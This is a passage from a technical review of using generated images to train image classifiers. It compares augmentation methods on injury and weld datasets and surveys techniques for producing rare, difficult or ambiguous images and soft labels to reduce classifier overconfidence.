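- IP-Adapter, which uses a photograph as a visual reference for a new picture;
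- DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a new concept from a few examples;
- DreamBooth combined with Img2Img;
- Stable Diffusion, with further training on the photographs and their captions;
- StyleGAN2, an older type of generator trained from scratch on the photographs;
- gpt-image-1.5, an OpenAI model that worked from written prompts and never saw the photographs.

With each method, they brought every class up to 2,000 training images. They compared the results with AugMix, a standard method that randomly distorts photographs to make new training images. The table shows the change in recall relative to AugMix for ResNet-50 classifiers, in percentage points, averaged over the classes in each task.

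| Method | Severe bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 |
| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| DreamBooth with Img2Img | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 |
| StyleGAN2 | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 |
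| gpt-image-1.5 | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 |

No method beat AugMix on all five tasks. The test photographs showed only about 63 subjects, so a few images could account for some of the large differences. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, which used a different classifier, gpt-image-1.5 gave the best result on severe bleeding, a recall of 82.5%. They suspect that the generator drew exaggerated, textbook wounds that were easy to detect. They also found that many generated pictures, especially those from gpt-image-1.5, were unrealistically clean, without the bad lighting, dirt or awkward camera angles of the photographs. Dirt can obscure a wound for this classifier, as the parked van can obscure the cyclist for the detector.

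Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the generated images were easier to classify. They left out StyleGAN2, which had copied some training images, and Stable Diffusion, whose pictures often didn't match the injuries. For each of the other five methods, they picked about 50 good images by hand and gave them to classifiers trained on real photographs with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on the generated images than on matched real ones, depending on the method, with the largest differences for DreamBooth and Img2Img. When they plotted the images in feature space, a simpler boundary could separate the generated classes.

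This agrees with Adamkiewicz and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on photographs recognised generated pictures far better than one trained on generated pictures recognised photographs. It further supports the first two links of the claim in a field far from web photographs, but the study's design weakens that support in several ways.

The researchers chose the 50 images for being coherent and matching their labels, which probably favoured clear cases over ambiguous ones. The test therefore shows that the best-looking generated images are easy, but it is weaker evidence about a typical batch.

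The researchers had also removed the ambiguous photographs at the start. This made the real images easier, so it can't explain why the generated ones were easier still. But it left few ambiguous examples for training the generators or for testing a classifier's confidence.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results are consistent with generated images being simpler, but don't establish that this caused the disappointing performance. They measured only recall, which doesn't directly measure calibration. The classifiers in the difficulty test were also trained on real photographs, whereas the claim is about models trained on generated ones.

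A second dataset makes it less likely that the disappointing results came only from having so few photographs. Zhang and colleagues started with 500 real images per class of robotic welds and again brought each class up to 2,000. AugMix reached a recall of 80.5%, while the five generation methods reached between 75.4% and 77.8%. They didn't repeat the difficulty test on the welds.

Finally, they added the hand-picked images of injuries to the real training set. Without AugMix, the classifiers tended to give the most common answer every time. With AugMix applied to both real and generated images, recall ranged from 15.9% lower to 23.9% higher than with AugMix alone, depending on the method and the injury. Img2Img improved four of the five tasks, while gpt-image-1.5 improved only one. Because the researchers had picked these images for clarity, the experiment doesn't show whether deliberately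 difficult ones would have helped more.

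## Can generated ambiguous images correct the overconfidence?

Methods for making generated images less typical often don't distinguish unusual images from ambiguous ones. An ice-cream van with a giant plastic cone on its roof is unusual, but nobody would take it for a camper, whereas people could easily disagree about what to call a less striking delivery van with one curtained window. Only the ambiguous images bear directly on the claim about overconfidence, because training on unusual but unmistakable vans doesn't teach a classifier to answer "van" with a confidence of 0.6.

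Rare images can help indirectly by filling in parts of feature space where the classifier would otherwise extrapolate, and they may teach it to recognise rare objects such as velomobiles. But correcting overconfidence on disputed images requires pictures from near the class boundary with labels in the right proportions, and those proportions matter more than the number of pictures.

### Rare but clear images

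Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, found that ordinary samples from their ImageNet generator were spread between crowded and sparse regions of feature space much as real photographs are. A developer who wants mostly rare pictures must therefore generate a great many and discard the rest, or steer the sampler. Sehwag and colleagues steer it with two extra pushes at every denoising step:

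1. A classifier turns the partly denoised picture into features and measures how far they lie from the centre of the requested class, allowing for how widely that class is spread. They call this distance the hardness score. The first push raises the score for the requested class relative to the scores for all other classes.
2. A second network, trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, pushes the picture towards "real". Without it, a strong first push ruins the image, since a garbled picture is also far from the centre of its class.

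Steering saves a lot of computing time. In the hardest range timed, making 5,000 images on one graphics processor took 2.8 days with steering, compared with 16.8 days when generating images and discarding the unsuitable ones.

The first push could also produce ambiguous images, because moving away from one class relative to the others means moving towards a class boundary. Sehwag and colleagues got equivalent results by lowering the classifier's probability for the requested class. This reverses guidance, lowering w below 1 in the idealised formula p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ. At w = 0.5, a classifier trained on the generated images would learn a cyclist probability of 0.47 for the van at dusk instead of the true 0.6, so too much correction would make it underconfident. The real method fixes the length of each push, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

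The sampler mostly produced rare images by changing the lighting, zoom, viewpoint or background. Several had nearest real neighbours from a different class, but Sehwag and colleagues judged that they showed the requested class correctly and attributed the mismatch to the feature extractor. Such images are hard for a network but easy for a person, and training on them should make the network more certain.

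Later work drops the classes. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) uses the fact that denoising networks tend to lose unusual features. When a network estimates the original from a heavily noised photograph of a face in a hat, its best single estimate is an average over all the faces that could lie under the noise. Most of those have no hat, so the hat tends to vanish. The distance between the original and the estimate is the *minority score*, which is high for unusual images. Um, Lee and Ye score the training images, sort them into levels of rarity, and train a classifier to recognise the level from a noisy image. They then use ordinary classifier guidance to steer generation towards the rarest level.

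Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, removed the extra classifier, which had taken 40 days of processor time to train for one ImageNet model. At a given step, their sampler estimates the finished picture, adds noise to the estimate, and denoises it to get a second estimate. If the two differ, the picture probably contains something unusual, and the sampler moves in the direction that increases the difference. Applying this guidance at every fifth step was enough, and they weaken it as the noise fades so that it doesn't disturb fine detail.

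Both versions brought the output much closer to the rarest real pictures. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the distance to those pictures (a variant of FID, so lower is better) was 75.4 for ordinary sampling, 27.3 for the 2023 method and 18.6 for the 2024 one. But neither method measures whether an image could belong to another class, so the rare images they generate need not be ambiguous. In a set of brain scans, the targeted rare cases showed signs of degenerative disease, and a scan showing severe shrinkage can be both rare and unmistakable. Applied to cyclists, minority guidance would probably produce some half-hidden riders, but also riders in carnival costumes or on penny-farthings.

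Selecting pictures after generation can also favour rarity. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the real images of each class into those that are the nearest neighbour of some other image and those that are not. Generated pictures resembled the first group more, and classifiers did worse on the second. New photographs would probably resemble the first group more too, since it consists of images that others lie close to. The finding therefore shows a bias in generators only if the difference is smaller for held-out photographs. The paper's selection rule rewards pictures that stay close to a real image but differ from the common pattern, which again favours the ice-cream van over the half-converted camper.

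### Difficult images

*Training Data Synthesis with Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets a developer request a picture of a given difficulty. Difficulty is one minus the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. A picture of a church that the classifier recognises with 0.95 confidence has a difficulty of 0.05.

They score every real photograph in a dataset this way and then train Stable Diffusion further on those photographs. A small added network converts the difficulty score and the class into extra inputs alongside the text caption. The trained generator then accepts a difficulty score along with the prompt. For "garbage truck", high scores gave crowded scenes, and low scores gave an obvious truck against a clean background.

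They built it because further training on a target dataset, which developers do to make generated pictures match real ones, yielded mostly easy pictures. When they adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, without any difficulty control, about 80% of its output had a difficulty below 0.1. This result fits the claim that generators make few ambiguous images, but alone it doesn't show how much of the easiness came from the generator. Imagenette's creator chose its classes because they are easy to classify, so most of its photographs are probably easy too.

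Wang and colleagues then sorted those pictures by difficulty and added each group separately to the real training set, each time using a quarter as many pictures as Imagenette contains. Training on photographs alone gave 93.0% accuracy. Adding easy pictures raised it to 93.6% and adding moderately difficult ones (0.1 to 0.5) raised it to 94.2%, but adding the hardest ones lowered it to 92.0%.

The loss may come from the labels, because each picture kept its class as a hard label. If the scoring classifier were calibrated on these pictures, only 30% of those with a difficulty of 0.7 would belong to their labelled class, so most of their labels would be wrong. Some of the hardest pictures were probably generator failures, some were cluttered scenes that any person could recognize, and some may have been ambiguous. The difficulty score does not distinguish between these three kinds, but only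 the ambiguous pictures need soft labels, and only the generator failures should be discarded.

### Images between two classes

A sampler can also aim straight for the boundary. Rahimi and Marcel (2026), in *ScoreMix*, run the denoising network once for each of two classes at every step and follow the average of the two scores:

mixed score = ½ · s(x | A) + ½ · s(x | B)

Scores are gradients of log-probabilities, so averaging two of them corresponds to taking the square root of the product of the two probabilities. An ideal sampler would therefore generate pictures in proportion to p(x) · √(p(A | x) · p(B | x)). The square root is 0.5 for a picture that is equally likely to be either class and about 0.1 for one that is 99% likely to be A. Relative to how common each picture is, the sampler would generate the ambiguous one about five times as often as the clear one, which is the reverse of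 what guidance does. Like guidance, mixed sampling only approximates its ideal target.

Rahimi and Marcel use blended images to make a face recogniser better at telling people apart, not to teach it uncertainty. They trained on 160,000 photographs of 10,000 people, with each person as a class. Each pair of people they blend becomes a new class, a third person whom the recogniser must learn to tell apart from both sources. This suits faces, since a real face belongs to only one person. Accuracy rose by up to 7 points across eight benchmarks, and blending people whom the recogniser already found very different worked best. To correct overconfidence about vans and campers, a developer would instead blend similar classes and split the label between them.

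An older experiment bears on whether sharp generators can make ambiguous pictures at all. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) searched a generator's output for images where a classifier gave each of two classes a probability of about 0.5. The search is a random walk through the generator's internal codes that spends more time where the classifier's output is near that target. The experiment used handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The generators were a variational autoencoder, which made blurry pictures, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which made sharper, more realistic ones.

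With the blurry generator, they found ambiguous examples for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits and 28 of the 45 pairs of clothes. With the GAN they rarely found any, either because the search failed or because the classifier is seldom unsure about sharp pictures. To find out which, they trained a second classifier to always split its prediction between each digit and the next one, then repeated the search on the same GAN. The search succeeded for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier was responsible. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the second search may have been easier. Every ordinary 0 met the new target of "0 or 1", whereas a genuine boundary between two digits may be a very thin strip that the search could miss.

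The result also doesn't show whether the GAN made no ambiguous digits or the classifier was overconfident about them. People's votes on the GAN's pictures would have distinguished these possibilities. Ambiguous predictions were rare on the real test sets too, where only 12 of 10,000 digits and 162 of 10,000 clothing pictures had two classes with confidences between 40% and 60%. Booth and colleagues didn't train on their ambiguous images, leaving that to future work.

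Anyone who uses a classifier to look for ambiguous pictures faces the same difficulty, because an overconfident classifier hides them. That includes Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, a method for choosing among pictures that a generator has already made. They first train a scoring classifier on real images only, and give each candidate three scores:

- a boundary weight a = exp(−Δ² / 2τ²), where Δ is the gap between the two highest class probabilities and τ sets how wide a strip counts as "near the boundary";
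- the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure;
- a support score between 0 and 1, which is low for candidates far from any real image in feature space.

The method multiplies the three scores, takes a square root and subtracts a term for how many real images already lie nearby. A candidate ranks high if it is uncertain, plausible and has few real images near it. The support score guards against garbled pictures, which also make a classifier unsure. The method avoids near-duplicates and stops adding pictures when the expected benefit of one more falls below a threshold.

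It also changes the labels:

soft label = (1 − a) · (label from the prompt) + a · (scoring classifier's probabilities)

For example, the scoring classifier might rate a picture made with the prompt "van" as 0.55 van and 0.45 camper. The gap is 0.10, and with τ at about 0.15 the boundary weight is 0.8. The label changes from (1, 0) to (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.55, 0.8 × 0.45) = (0.64, 0.36). A picture rated 0.95 van and 0.05 camper has a boundary weight of almost zero, so it keeps the label (1, 0).

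### Who labels an ambiguous picture?

If the picture in this example is truly a van 55% of the time, its new label still gives "van" slightly too high a probability, because a fifth of the label comes from the prompt. Similar pictures made with the prompt "camper" would get the label (0.44, 0.56). With equal numbers of pictures from both prompts, the average label for "van" is 0.54, close to the true 0.55. Hard labels would average 0.50 for the same pictures, but 1 if all the pictures came from the prompt "van". Soft labels therefore protect against an uneven supply of pictures from the two prompts, which guidance makes likely.

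Soft labels don't protect against a bad scoring classifier. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and rates the same picture 0.85 to 0.15. Even with the weight held at 0.8, the label becomes (0.88, 0.12), and the wider gap would lower the weight and harden the label further. The new classifier would then learn the old one's overconfidence. Moturu and colleagues acknowledge that soft labels can't correct systematic errors in the generator or the scoring model. In their test on cats and dogs, the scoring model was trained on only 25 real photographs of each.

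A developer could reduce this error by first correcting the scoring classifier's confidence with a temperature fitted to individual people's answers. That wouldn't help if the classifier extrapolates wrongly to the new pictures, which by design come from regions with little data.

People can label generated pictures directly, but at the CIFAR-10H rate of about 51 answers per image, 50,000 pictures would need 2.55 million answers. If the set contains many similar ambiguous pictures, one answer for each may be enough, since the network averages over similar pictures. That would take 50,000 answers, or 250 people labelling 200 pictures each.

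The annotators shouldn't see the prompt, because it could sway their answers. A developer who keeps a model's labels to save money is likely to teach the vision model some outright errors along with the uncertainty, judging by the generated digits that Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel.

### What the methods gained

Most of these methods improved accuracy, though sometimes by little more than a simpler use of the same generator did. The table compares training on real images alone, with ordinary or randomly chosen generated images added, and with the method's images added.

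| Method and task | Real images only | Plus ordinary generated images | Plus images from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Um and Ye, 40 facial attributes (F1 score) | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| Wang and colleagues, Imagenette (accuracy, %) | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, bird species (accuracy, %) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, car models (accuracy, %) | 89.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 |
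| Wang and colleagues, pet breeds (accuracy, %) | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Moturu and colleagues, cats and dogs (accuracy, %) | 80.4 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

Difficulty control helped most with birds and cars, where many classes look alike and boundary cases are presumably common. For cats and dogs, the method beat a random choice of candidates by 0.4 points, less than the variation of about 1.7 points between runs. The method may have had little to choose from. Moturu and colleagues generated 50 candidates per class with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 6.0, which under the idealised formula produces few ambiguous images.

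Their artificial test comes closer to the claim. The data were points in two interlocking crescents, and they deliberately took the real training points from outside the centre of the boundary, leaving the same kind of gap that prototypical images would leave. Filling the gap raised accuracy from 88.6% to 94.5%. Randomly chosen candidates reached 93.0%, so most of the gain came from having any points there. They plot the classifier's probabilities but report accuracy and AUROC, not calibration.

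The other evaluations have the same limitation, because better accuracy near a boundary is only weak evidence about a model's confidence there. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, Um and Ye report F1, precision and recall for their classifiers, and the face benchmarks measure whether the recogniser matches the right people. Sehwag and colleagues and Um and colleagues mainly measured how rare and how realistic their images were.

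One earlier paper, however, gives a reason to expect that boundary images would help here too. *On-Manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), which Moturu and colleagues list among related methods, trains classifiers on images altered to be hard for them but kept realistic. Judging by its title, this improves calibration. But the paper predates text-to-image diffusion models, so it didn't test classifiers trained on their output.

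The Imagenette experiment could test the remedy with only small changes. Researchers could add the same number of easy, moderate or hard generated pictures to a generated training set, label each group once with the prompt and once with people's answers, and measure the signed gap on real photographs grouped by how much people disagree. If missing ambiguous images cause the overconfidence, the moderate and hard groups with human labels should shrink the gap on disputed photographs, and the easy group should not. If hard (single-class) labels are the cause, the same pictures with prompt labels should not shrink it.

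### Simpler means

Lowering the guidance scale takes no extra work and reduces sharpening. The prompts then label ambiguous pictures in something closer to the true ratio, so nobody has to relabel them. The remedy is only partial, because Stable Diffusion's pictures become incoherent near w = 1. Zhao and Schwing propose repairing generated pictures after sampling with flow matching, which trains a network to move one collection of points onto another, so that pictures near class boundaries end up closer to real ones.

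Detailed prompts take almost as little effort. They raised coverage in Adamkiewicz and colleagues' tests and lowered the clones' ECE in Singh and colleagues' tests. A developer could also leave the class out of the prompt, as in "a dark shape behind a parked van at dusk". Guidance should then no longer push the shape towards looking like a cyclist, but people would have to label what they see in each image because the prompt wouldn't supply a label.

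Simulated occlusion avoids the labelling problem for images that are ambiguous because evidence is missing. A developer can paste a van over a clear picture of a cyclist, a pedestrian with a bicycle or a parked bicycle, and the original label is still certain to be right. Because the three covered pictures look alike, the network has to divide its probability among the three labels. Blur, darkness and low resolution should work the same way, as noise did in the experiments by Sastry and colleagues.

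The proportions of the three originals still have to match real traffic. With equal numbers of each, the classifier would learn a probability of one third for each, when the true split is 60:30:10. The developer needs counts from real traffic, or must correct the classifier's probabilities afterwards. Pasted edges are another risk, since the network may become less confident only on pictures with a cut-out outline and stay overconfident about real vans. Occlusion also doesn't help with overlapping classes, where only people can supply the proportions.

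Mixing real images into the training set has the best measured record. In the CLIP experiments by Singh and colleagues, mixtures gave a lower ECE than real or generated images alone. The mixtures contained whatever ambiguous photographs the web supplies, with their own captions. A company that operates cars can do better, because it can often label an ambiguous frame from the next second of video. These frames have natural textures and real occlusion, and their labels occur in the proportions the car encounters.
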